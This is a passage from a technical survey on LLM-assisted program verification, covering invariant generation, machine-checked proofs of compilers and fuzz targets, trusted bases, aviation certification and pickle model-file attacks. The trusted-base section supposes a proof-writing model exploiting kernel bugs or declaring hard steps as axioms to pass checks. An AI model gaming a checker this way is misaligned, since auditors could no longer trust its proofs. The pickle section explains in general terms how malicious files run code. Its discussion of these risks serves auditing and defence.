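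There appears to be a mistake in it. GELU is

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. The caption to the GELU figure describes the function as monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction, and takes the constant bounds from its values at the ends of the input range. But GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.170 near $x=-0.75$ and then rises. The caption's method gives wrong bounds for any range with this minimum inside it:

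| Input range | Bounds from the two ends | True range of GELU |
|---|---|---|
| $[-2,-0.1]$ | $[-0.0455,-0.0460]$ | $[-0.170,-0.0455]$ |
| $[-2,1]$ | $[-0.0455,0.841]$ | $[-0.170,0.841]$ |

In the first row, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so the interval is empty. A simple sanity check would catch that. The second interval looks normal but leaves out the values from −0.170 to −0.0455.

The paper doesn't print the generated code for GELU, so the code may be right and only the caption wrong. If the code follows the caption, the rule is unsound, and the 94.0% in the table is not the share of images with a valid proof. The rest of the description is correct. GELU's linear bounds enclose the curve. For example, the figure uses $x/2$ as a lower bound, which is valid for negative $x$ because $\Phi(x)$ is then less than $1/2$. The bounds described for ELU and Sigmoid are also sound.

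A solver might have detected the problem. LinSyn, a 2022 system, uses a different solver, dReal, to check linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions.

### Solver-based methods without a language model

Compilers also use transfer functions to work out what values code can produce, which helps them simplify it. An unsound transfer function can make a compiler generate wrong machine code, as has happened in both GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Peng, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Nice to Meet You*, point out that many operations have no transfer function. LLVM has them for only 30 of its 1,713 special operations for x86-64 processors, and has to assume that the others could return any value.

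The tool NiceToMeetYou generates rules by making random changes to small programs and keeping the changes that improve precision. An SMT solver then checks whether the rules are sound. A precise rule is often too complicated to find all at once, so the tool finds several simple ones and takes the overlap of their outputs. The overlap is sound because every sound rule's output contains all the true results.

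For instance, suppose `x` is in $[2,5]$ and `y` is in $[3,4]$, and we want the range of the larger of the two. One rule says that the result is at least the lower bound of `x`, which is 2. Another says that it is at least the lower bound of `y`, which is 3. A third says that it is at most the larger of the two upper bounds, which is 5. None of these rules is precise on its own, but their overlap is $[3,5]$, the best possible answer. The search scores each new rule on inputs that the earlier rules handled badly, to avoid finding the same rule repeatedly.

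Peng and colleagues compared the new rules with LLVM's own, which developers have refined for more than 20 years. The new rules added precision for 7 of 47 operations in a domain that tracks individual bits, and for 19 of 47 in a domain of ranges. With a hand-written step that combines information from different domains, they were more precise than LLVM's for 22 of the 47.

Spear, Wang and colleagues' tool for machine arithmetic, takes a formula for a whole piece of code and finds the smallest and largest possible values of each variable. It doesn't need a rule for each operation. In the earlier example `y = x; z = x - y;`, both values for `z` are 0, whereas applying the best interval rule to each statement in turn gave only $[-1,1]$.

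Spear finds a maximum one bit at a time, starting with the most significant. For example, if the first two bits of a three-bit number can't both be 1 and the last two can't both be 0, the solver first confirms that the first bit can be 1. The second must then be 0 and the third 1, so the maximum is 101 in binary, or 5. A 32-bit maximum needs only about 32 solver queries, although each one can be hard. The bounds of different variables don't depend on each other, so Spear can compute them in parallel. With eight processor cores, it solved 45% to 52% more problems than two existing optimisers and was 7.4 and 5.4 times as fast on average.

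However, an analyser may need thousands of these queries for a single program, whereas a verified rule, once found, is ordinary code that runs quickly. A language model can help find such rules, but it may not be necessary. None of these papers compares a model with random search on the same operations.

### Guessing loop invariants

A transfer function applies to every program, while a loop invariant applies to one loop. Suppose that $P$ is true before a loop, that the loop repeats its body $S$ while $B$ is true, and that $Q$ should be true afterwards. An invariant $I$ proves this if

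$$P \Rightarrow I,\qquad \{I \land B\}\ S\ \{I\},\qquad I \land \neg B \Rightarrow Q$$

The middle condition means that if $I$ and $B$ are true before the body runs, $I$ is still true afterwards. In the add-3 loop, the invariant that `i` is a multiple of 3 between 0 and 102 meets all three conditions.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for one invariant per program and gives it to UAutomizer, the verifier that checked the models' witnesses in the termination experiment. In one example, the program's final assertion is `x != 700`, and the model proposes that `x` always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Since 700 is divisible by 7, this invariant is enough to prove the assertion. An invariant stating that `x` is positive would also be true, but it would not help prove the assertion.

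Quokka runs two queries in parallel. One checks whether the suggested invariant is always true, and the other checks whether the assertion holds if we assume the invariant.

- If both answers are yes, the assertion holds.
- If the assertion fails even with the assumption, it also fails in the original program, because an assumption can only rule out runs.
- In every other case, Quokka reports no result.

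The model's suggestion becomes part of a C program, so it must not change what the program does. If a model wrote `x = 3` instead of `x == 3`, the program would set `x` to 3 instead of checking whether it equals 3. Quokka therefore rejects suggestions that contain assignments or increments.

Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 programs from SV-COMP. For four of the models, the table shows how many programs each helped solve that UAutomizer couldn't solve alone in the same time.

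| Model | Verified invariants (of 866) | Extra programs solved in 60 seconds | Extra programs solved in 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |

The models mostly save time on problems that UAutomizer would eventually solve. With eight guesses per program, GPT-5.2 helped solve 25 extra programs within 60 seconds and three within 500 seconds. The gains are small partly because Wei and colleagues focused on programs that UAutomizer can solve. UAutomizer solved none of a set of 47 harder programs within ten minutes. Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24 of them, taking 29 seconds each on average. LEMUR, an earlier system that calls the model repeatedly and backtracks when a guess fails, solved 20 with the same model and took 107 seconds on average.

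The model's unsuccessful guesses are usually true. Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which UAutomizer ran out of time, and only seven of the suggested invariants were wrong. In 19 cases, the model had repeated the assertion it was supposed to help prove, and in four more it had made only a slight change. For the assertion $y^2 - 2x + y = 0$, for example, it suggested $x = y(y+1)/2$, which is the same equation rearranged.

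The verifier can also fail to prove a correct suggestion. In one program, `c` and `y` both start at 0 and increase by one on every pass through the loop, so they are always equal. The model suggested this equality, but UAutomizer could not prove it in time.

### Learning from a failed guess

When a model's guess fails, the solver can often show why, but models have not always made good use of that information. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, 2025) tested models from 2024 on 210 problems. The best set-up found a correct invariant for 78% of them, but the models repaired at most 16% of their wrong invariants, even when given the variable values that caused the failure.

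Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, look for the mistake in the model's reasoning instead. Their tool, LORIS, works on programs like this one, where $m$ is positive:

```c
int j = 1, a = 0;
while (j <= m) {
    a += unknown() ? 1 : -1;
    j += 1;
}
assert(-m <= a && a <= m);
```

The model suggested that `a` always lies between $-(j-1)$ and $j-1$, and that `j` is at least 1. Both are true, but they don't prove the assertion. After the loop, all we know about `j` is that it is greater than $m$. If `j` could be $m+5$, then `a` could be $m+4$.

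LORIS asks the model to explain step by step why the assertion follows, then has a model translate each step into a logical implication. One step was

$$j > m \ \Rightarrow\ j = m+1$$

The solver found that this is invalid, and LORIS reported the wrong step to the model. The model then added the missing fact, $j \le m+1$, and the proof succeeded. A bad translation could produce misleading feedback, but it couldn't make LORIS accept a false invariant, because Frama-C checks the final result.

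With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Two earlier systems, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 with the same model. The extra feedback makes LORIS slower, with successful runs averaging 56 seconds compared with 12 for Clause2Inv. All 460 programs have only one loop and one function, so they are much simpler than most real software.

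Loops that behave differently in different phases are harder. In one example, `x` and `w` start at 0 and `x` goes up by one on each pass. While `x` is less than `z`, `w` also goes up by one, and after that it goes down by two. If `z` is positive, the invariant needs a separate part for each phase:

$$(x \le z \land w = x)\ \lor\ (x \ge z \land w = 3z-2x)$$

*Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to propose a part of the invariant for each branch of the loop. When the solver finds a counterexample, the paper's tool, CLOVER, identifies the branch it belongs to and has the model replace only that part. Sometimes the counterexample crosses from one branch to another, and a model has to identify the faulty part. A mistake here wastes a round, but the solver still checks the complete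 invariant.

CLOVER solved 35 of 54 multiphase programs using GPT-5.1. The best other system that uses a language model solved 29, and the best tool without one, ImplCheck, solved 22. ImplCheck took 9 seconds on average, compared with 167 for CLOVER, so it makes sense to try ImplCheck first. Without the ability to repair one branch at a time, CLOVER solved only 27 programs.

Researchers are also training smaller models for this task. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned one on invariants from UAutomizer, but this raised its number of verified invariants only from 419 to 431. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) investigates how to choose better training examples, and *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) uses models that run on users' own machines. One reason to prefer local models is that companies can withdraw commercial ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in 2026, so, as *Learning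 from Mutants* (2026) notes, nobody can now reproduce early experiments that used it to find invariants. Anyone who saved the invariants can still verify them, because the check doesn't need the model.

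## Machine-checked proofs, and what an auditor must still trust

When a solver confirms a transfer function or a loop invariant, the guarantee doesn't cover the surrounding code, which may still contain mistakes. A *proof assistant* can extend the guarantee to a whole program. A person or a language model writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in the assistant's formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. The projects below use the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

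Write $A(p)$ for the answer that an analyser $A$ gives about a program $p$, and $\mathrm{Safe}(p)$ for "no run of $p$ has an error of the stated kind". One can then try to prove either of two theorems:

$$\forall p.\ \big(A(p)=\text{safe}\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Safe}(p)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathrm{Safe}(p_0)$$

The formula on the left means that the analyser is sound. One proof of it covers every program. The formula on the right is only about the program $p_0$. Proving it requires no analyser, but the proof doesn't cover the next version of $p_0$.

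### A borrow checker that accepts only safe programs

The programming language Rust prevents many memory errors by rejecting risky programs at compile time. Its compiler includes a *borrow checker*, which looks for references (a kind of pointer) that might outlive the memory they refer to:

```rust
let mut v = Box::new(1);
let r = &mut *v;
v = Box::new(2);
println!("{}", *r);
```

The first line reserves memory for the number 1, and the second makes `r` a reference to that memory. In Rust's terms, `r` borrows from `v`. The third line gives `v` new memory and frees the old memory. The last line would then read freed memory, so the compiler rejects the program.

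Polonius is an experimental algorithm that will replace Rust's current borrow checker. *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2026) proves in Rocq that a version of it is sound, meaning that no program the checker accepts will ever use a reference to freed memory when run.

Their version is an abstract interpretation. At each line, the analyser keeps a set of the places each reference may borrow. As with intervals, the set may include extra places but never omits a real one. After the second line above, the set for `r` contains `*v`, the memory that `v` owns. The third line writes to `v`, which overlaps with `*v`, so the analyser marks the set as invalid. The last line uses `r`, so the analyser reports an error.

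The official Polonius reports this error one line earlier, at the write on the third line, because it first works backwards through the program and finds that `r` is used later. Wu and colleagues report the error only when their analysis reaches that use, so the analysis can run entirely forwards. This let them reuse a fixed-point solver that already had a soundness proof in CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq.

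Their argument has three steps:

1. They define exactly how a program runs, with every reference carrying the set of places it really borrows. A run stops with an error if it breaks the borrowing rules. Wu and colleagues prove that if any run can stop in this way, the analyser reports an error.
2. If no run stops in this way, the program uses its references in stack order. Suppose that `x` borrows from `v` and `y` borrows from `x`, so that all three reach the same memory. The program must finish with `y` before it uses `x` again, and finish with `x` before it uses `v`.
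3. Stack order prevents the use of freed memory. Only an operation through `x` or `v` could free the memory that `y` refers to, and the program can't perform one until it has finished with `y`.

The analyser looks at each function separately and relies on the function's signature when other code calls it. A wrong signature could therefore hide an error, as in this function, adapted from an example by Wu and colleagues:

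```rust
fn pick<'p, 'q, 'out>(
    first: &'p mut i32,
    second: &'q mut i32,
    want_first: bool,
) -> &'out mut i32
where
    'q: 'out,
{
    if want_first { first } else { second }
}
```

The `where` line lets the result borrow whatever `second` borrows, but it doesn't cover `first`, which the function returns when `want_first` is true. If callers relied on this signature, one might free the memory behind `first` and keep using the result. The checker compares the signature with the function's body and rejects `pick` until the programmer adds `'p: 'out`. A model's label for a library function in IRIS is a similar kind of specification, but nothing compares it with the function's code.

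The checker also rejects some safe programs, as expected from Rice's theorem. If a structure holds two references with the same declared lifetime, one to `v1` and one to `v2`, the analyser keeps a single set for both, so it may reject a change to `v1` even when the program is using only the reference to `v2`.

The theorem covers only a core subset of Rust, which includes references, structures and function calls but not slices (views of part of an array), generic types, traits (interfaces that several types share), closures (functions that capture nearby variables) or unsafe code. Most real Rust programs use several of the omitted features. Wu and colleagues also assume that the compiler's other checks have ruled out badly typed values, uninitialised variables and the use of values that have moved elsewhere.

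The proof covers their own implementation, not the one in the Rust compiler. They tested extensively whether the two agree, but the theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the compiler's code. It also doesn't cover an out-of-bounds index like the one in `put`, because borrow checking deals only with invalid references. Safe Rust relies on a run-time monitor to catch bad indices.

Wu and colleagues had about 100 pages of proofs on paper, which a language model translated into Rocq under human guidance. A gap in the paper proofs could have stopped the work but not produced a false theorem, because Rocq's kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

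### A compiler stage in 96 hours

A compiler is another program that people can verify once and use many times. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, prove one stage of CertiCoq correct. CertiCoq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language. The stage gives a name to every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x), h(y))` becomes:

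```text
a = g(x)
b = h(y)
r = f(a, b)
```

Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage, and Claude used that proof as a template. The new proof took about 96 hours and has roughly 7,800 lines, compared with 5,300 for the template. Paraskevopoulou guided the work in plain language and reviewed the results but wrote none of the Rocq proofs. An earlier attempt to write the same proof by hand had stalled because of the proof's complexity and a lack of time.

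Write $T(e)$ for the transformed version of a program $e$, and $e \Downarrow v$ for "$e$ finishes with the value $v$". In simplified form, the theorem for whole programs is

$$e \Downarrow v\ \Rightarrow\ \exists v'.\ \big(T(e)\Downarrow v'\ \text{ and }\ v\approx v'\big)$$

The theorem applies only to programs that terminate. If $e$ runs forever, $T(e)$ could stop with a wrong answer and the theorem would still be true. The template has a method for such programs, but Claude proved with a counterexample that it doesn't work here. The gap should matter little for CertiCoq, because Rocq normally accepts only programs that terminate. It would be serious in a compiler for web servers, which run until someone stops them.

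The relation $\approx$ compares data piece by piece but treats any two functions as equal, so the whole-program theorem proves less than its name suggests. If a program returns a function, the theorem doesn't establish that the compiled function computes the right results. The more detailed theorem behind it does relate functions to their translations, so the compiler stage may well be fine, but an auditor would need to read that theorem to check.

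### 239 test programs from 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the verification company Theorem. In that project, Claude proved security properties of individual programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A library can't run by itself, so its developers write small test programs, called fuzz targets, that pass generated input to some of its functions.

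According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. For each one, Claude proved that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer would try only a tiny fraction of them.

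The theorems are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. Each program has a single thread, contains all the library code it needs, and runs with a fixed amount of memory on a formal model of Linux. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

Along the way, Claude found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. A proof about a patched program doesn't cover old copies that people are still running. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove correct.

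A fuzz target may also exercise only part of what a function can do. This one would test `put`:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (size > 0) put(data[0], 5);
    return 0;
}
```

The input consists of unsigned bytes, so `data[0]` is between 0 and 255, and the program never passes `put` a negative index. The test in `put` rejects any index above 7. Claude could therefore prove that this program never writes outside the table. The proof would be valid even though `put` still has its bug, and another program that calls `put(-1, 5)` would be unsafe.

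### What a proof costs now

The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's proof took 20 person-years and has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. For the OSS-Fuzz project, the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) averages about 750,000 lines of proof per entry point. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts Claude's output at a billion lines, but nobody will read it at either length.

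Comparing a few weeks with 20 years overstates the gain, because the theorems are different. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Anthropic's theorem doesn't require correct output, so a decompression library that always returned the wrong file without crashing could satisfy it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verifies a program against a more demanding specification. The program uses `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't decrypt earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after a theft. The model-written proofs have about 6.5 million lines, more than 100 times the roughly 60,000 that *Machine-Generated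 Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives for the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. It covered a small command-line program that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. It did not cover key generation, and the proofs assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are secure. Most of the properties hold against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof, which uses a more idealised model of cryptography, covers the secrecy of the opening handshake against a future quantum computer.

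### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for its guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. For a proof about software, it can include all of the following:

| Part of the trusted base | A fault that would leave the proof valid and the program unsafe |
|---|---|
| Theorem statement | The theorem allows the error that people care about |
| Description of the language or processor | The description gives the wrong result for an instruction |
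| Proof checker | The kernel accepts an invalid step |
| Compiler, for proofs about source code | The machine code behaves differently from the source |
| Hardware and operating system | The processor departs from its manual, or another process changes the program's memory |

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense. The kernel is a small amount of verified code that, in Kleppmann's view, is almost certain to reject an invalid proof, and the model can then try again. This is mostly right, but kernels are not perfect. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past faults that let people prove false statements. A person who hit such a fault might never notice, but a model that makes millions of attempts has many more chances to hit one and is, in effect, rewarded when it does. Running the proof through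 a second, independently written checker reduces the risk.

A proof can also rest on an *axiom*, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean and Rocq both have a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. An auditor should run it, because a model could finish a proof by declaring the hard part an axiom.

If the theorem is about machine code, an auditor doesn't have to trust the compiler. Anthropic, DeepMind and the security firm Zellic all chose this approach. Leip (2026) describes Zellic's work in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and argues that a processor is also simpler to model in full than a source language. The method works for any programming language and for hand-written machine code.

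However, proofs about machine code are longer, and they hold for only one build. Anthropic points out that most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Its proofs use RISC-V and a simpler library, musl. On RISC-V, musl's `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions, four of them branches. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps. A typical C program on x86 also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code begins.

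Zellic and its partner V12 proved a theorem about a complete run of an x86 program with glibc, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. They assume, among other things, that the processor is the same model as in their development machine, that Linux never refuses certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. A user with a different processor would have to check whether glibc selects the same instructions on it. A proof about software also cannot rule out a fault in the processor.

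### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

The theorem statement is the hardest part to check by machine, because only people can decide whether it captures what they want. Here is a Lean theorem that might seem to establish that `put` is safe:

```lean
theorem put_in_bounds (i : Nat) (h : i < 8) :
    0 ≤ i ∧ i < 8 :=
  ⟨Nat.zero_le i, h⟩
```

Lean accepts the theorem, which assumes that `i` is less than 8, as the test in `put` ensures, and concludes that `i` lies between 0 and 7. But the theorem declares `i` as a `Nat`, Lean's type for the natural numbers, which start at 0. It therefore assumes that `i` is not negative, which the C code fails to check. If `i` is instead an `Int`, Lean's type for the integers, the statement is false at $i=-1$ and has no proof.

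A theorem can also be empty. Most theorems about software have the form

$$(H_1 \land H_2 \land \dots \land H_n)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Safe}(p)$$

where each $H$ is an assumption about the inputs, the processor or the operating system. If two of the assumptions contradict each other, the formula is true for every program $p$, including one that always crashes. With a long list of assumptions, a reader might not see the contradiction. One safeguard is to prove that at least one real run satisfies all the assumptions together.

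Another way to test a specification is to put known bugs back into the program. DeepMind's researchers restored two historical bugs in test versions of the Signal program and obtained machine-checked proofs that each version violated a security theorem. Their specification is therefore strong enough to exclude those two bugs. As with a checker tested on one patch, this doesn't show which other bugs the specification would exclude.

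A correct theorem can be weaker than a short description of it suggests. Zellic's theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's `main` function ends as specified, but a run may also crash during glibc's start-up, before reaching `main`. The theorem limits what the program can do before such a crash, such as what it may print, so this is a reasonable choice for a security property. Proving that the program always starts would require a different theorem.

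Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a firm that sells this kind of expertise, but the examples above support their point. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but when a model writes both the specification and the proof, a finished proof may show only that the code matches the model's interpretation of it.

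In DeepMind's system, a person guides the agent that writes the specification, and other agents then search for proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so an agent can't make its task easier by weakening the theorem.

### What an auditor reads

An auditor reads the theorem and every definition it depends on, reviews the list of axioms, and reruns the kernel on the proof, but does not need to read the proof itself. For a theorem about machine code, the auditor must also confirm that the program in the proof is byte for byte the one in use.

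For Signal, an auditor has to read about 26,000 lines, including the description of the processor. The proof that nobody needs to read is 250 times as long. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 260 hours, and the auditor would need to know both cryptography and the AArch64 instruction set. A second project on the same processor can reuse the processor description, so its auditor needs to review only the project's own specification.

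A TyPatch rule or a KNighter checker is far shorter and easier to read, but an auditor can learn much less from reading it, because neither comes with a proof that it misses nothing.

### What certification asks for

Regulators of critical software want evidence that an outsider can examine, and the standards for aircraft are among the strictest. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could do. Level A, the highest, is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. Higher levels require more evidence, such as tests traceable to written requirements.

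DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, allows formal analysis to replace some of the reviews and tests. The analysis must be sound in the verifier's sense, and developers must state and justify every assumption. If they analyse source code, they must also show that compilation preserves the property. A proof about the machine code makes this step unnecessary. Developers must still run some tests on the real hardware.

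A proof that a program never crashes would satisfy only part of the standard, which starts from requirements such as "lower the landing gear when the pilot pulls the lever". A program that ignores the lever would violate that requirement even if it never crashed.

Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates required work and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means showing that the tool meets its own requirements when used as the project uses it. A language model that writes proofs should therefore not need qualification, because the kernel verifies its output, but the kernel itself would. If a language-model scan replaced a code review, developers would have to qualify the model, because nobody can verify a "no bug" verdict without doing the review again. They would probably have to repeat the qualification whenever the model changed.

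NIST's Ockham criteria, which Astrée and Frama-C met, are narrower because they apply only to a tool's answers about a set of test programs. Meeting them is good evidence about the tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool is sound or show anything about the software on a particular aircraft.

### Would cheap proofs make analysers unnecessary?

If a model can prove any program safe in a few weeks, building another analyser might be unnecessary. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the optimistic case that if AI automates the slow part of verification, developers could directly prove vulnerabilities absent instead of racing to patch them one by one. Galois sells formal verification, but the results of October and November 2026 support its premise. Kleppmann would go further and have AI prove its own code correct, which would make human review of that code unnecessary.

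Direct proofs can also cover properties that general analysers don't. Forward secrecy, for example, can't be expressed as an interval or a set of borrowed places. A direct proof can also succeed where an analyser raises a false alarm, because the model can look for an argument specific to that program.

The main objection is that software changes. Four weeks is quick for a proof about Signal, but developers may change a program many times in that period. A new version of the compiler can also invalidate a theorem about machine code, because it may produce different instructions from the same source. Models may learn to repair an old proof in minutes after a small edit, which would make this objection much weaker. For now, an analyser such as Infer can check each change during code review, and a borrow checker runs every time a programmer compiles.

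The size of a codebase is another obstacle to verifying it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines, and using other measures for larger ones or when results are needed sooner. Linux is well above that threshold, with tens of millions of lines.

Language models make direct proofs easier to write, and the work on Polonius shows that they also make it easier to prove an analyser sound. Proving the analyser sound seems the better use of effort for code that changes every day. A verified analyser could clear most of a program within minutes of each edit, and a model could then try to prove that the remaining warnings are false alarms. LLM4PFA dismissed real bugs because a model's judgement was enough to remove a warning. If removing a warning required a proof accepted by a kernel, a model that misjudged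 a real bug would fail to produce that proof, and the warning would stay.

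## AI infrastructure: model files, serving code and GPU kernels

The proofs by Anthropic and DeepMind concern compiled programs. Developers write most of the software around AI models in Python, whose behaviour is harder to predict from its source code. They write the fastest parts in low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs). People also load model files from strangers, and some of those files can run code.

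### Why loading a model can run code

A trained model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into Python. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that a pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding objects as well as data, and that Python executes those instructions on loading. Here is a small library whose models use pickle, adapted from an example by Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pickleball*:

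```python
class Tensor:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (read_weights, (self.filename,))

class Model:
    def __init__(self, weights: Tensor):
        self.weights = weights
```

When pickle saves a `Tensor`, it records the function name `read_weights` and the argument to pass to it. When Python loads the file, it looks up that function and calls it. An attacker can make a file that names a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that steal passwords this way.

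Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first includes older repositories, but they suggest that new projects are moving away from pickle while people still download the old files.

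### Forbidden lists, permitted lists and plain data

A model-file scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it, and most scanners look for functions on a forbidden list. A restricted loader checks each function while it loads the file and refuses any that is not on a permitted list. A third defence is a format such as SafeTensors, which stores only the weights and has no instruction for calling a function, so its safety doesn't depend on a correct list. The code that reads SafeTensors files could still contain an ordinary memory bug.

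Suppose that $N$ is the set of functions that harmless models need and $D$ is the set that can do damage. A forbidden list $F$ and a permitted list $A$ fail in different ways when they leave something out:

$$D \setminus F \neq \emptyset \ \Rightarrow\ \text{some attack can pass}\qquad\quad N \setminus A \neq \emptyset \ \Rightarrow\ \text{some harmless model fails to load}$$

Leaving a dangerous function off the forbidden list causes a miss that nobody may notice, whereas leaving a needed function off the permitted list causes a false alarm, and the user who can't load a model will probably complain. The set of needed functions, $N$, is also easier to write down than the set of dangerous ones, $D$, because a library's own code determines most of what its models need, while every package on the machine may add dangerous functions. Attackers do get past scanners, and both research groups built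 working examples.

The permitted list has the opposite weakness, because an unnecessary entry can let an attack through. A maintainer who adds functions in response to complaints therefore makes the loader less safe.

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has used a restricted loader by default since late 2024. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 (15.4%) contained a model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models will load. The text-analysis library Flair does this, leaving its users dependent on scanners.

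### PickleBall

PickleBall makes a separate permitted list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find out what a genuine model could contain, before it sees any model file. For the library above, the analysis goes as follows:

1. It starts with `Model`, which has no `__reduce__` method. It permits files to import `Model` and adds the type of its attribute, `Tensor`, to a queue.
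2. `Tensor` has a `__reduce__` method, so the analysis permits files to import and call the function that the method returns, `read_weights`. The argument is a piece of text, which pickle can rebuild without calling anything.
3. The queue is empty, so the analysis stops. It examines each class only once, so it always finishes.

The resulting policy lets a file create `Model` objects and call `read_weights`. PickleBall's loader replaces the standard pickle module and enforces the policy. If a file refers to something outside the policy, the loader substitutes a stub that raises an error if used. A model can therefore still load if the missing part is only a record of its training.

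Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | Method | Attacks missed (of 84) | Harmless models rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | forbidden list | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | forbidden list, applied during a trial load | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | one permitted list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | a permitted list for each library | 0 | 51 |

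PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models, or 79.8%, and they gave the same results as when loaded with ordinary pickle. PyTorch's loader accepted all 157 models from 12 of the libraries and none of the 95 from the other four. PickleBall loaded 155 of the 157 and 46 of the 95, so its advantage over PyTorch's loader comes entirely from those four libraries. They also account for 49 of the 51 models PickleBall rejected. Of the 51, 44 were YOLO image-recognition models, many of which referred to the same component by inconsistent names.

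Loading took 2.6% longer on average than with the version of pickle written in Python. The usual version is written in C and is faster, so the slowdown for most users would be larger. Generating a policy took 9 to 30 seconds per library. The researchers had to edit the source of five libraries by hand because the underlying analyser couldn't parse some newer Python syntax or find some types.

The test results are separate from what PickleBall guarantees by construction. Let $A$ now be the list of functions that a policy lets files call. The loader compares every function with $A$ just before calling it, so for any file,

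$$\text{the file makes the loader call } f \ \Rightarrow\ f \in A$$

This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also holds if the analysis of the library was wrong, because the loader enforces $A$ whatever $A$ contains. In Amer and colleagues' terms, PickleBall is a monitor and a scanner is a guard.

The guarantee doesn't show that the functions in $A$ are harmless. Each policy in the experiment let files call 61 to 64 functions, although the models from any one library used at most 11. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that uses only permitted functions, but they don't rule one out. The 84 malicious models are useful evidence here, since none of them could do its damage with the functions on any of the lists. By the calculation used for planted bugs, stopping all 84 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.5% on the share of similar attacks that would succeed. But the sample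 isn't random, because existing scanners had found 82 of the models and the researchers made the other two.

### DITTO and the case for judging context

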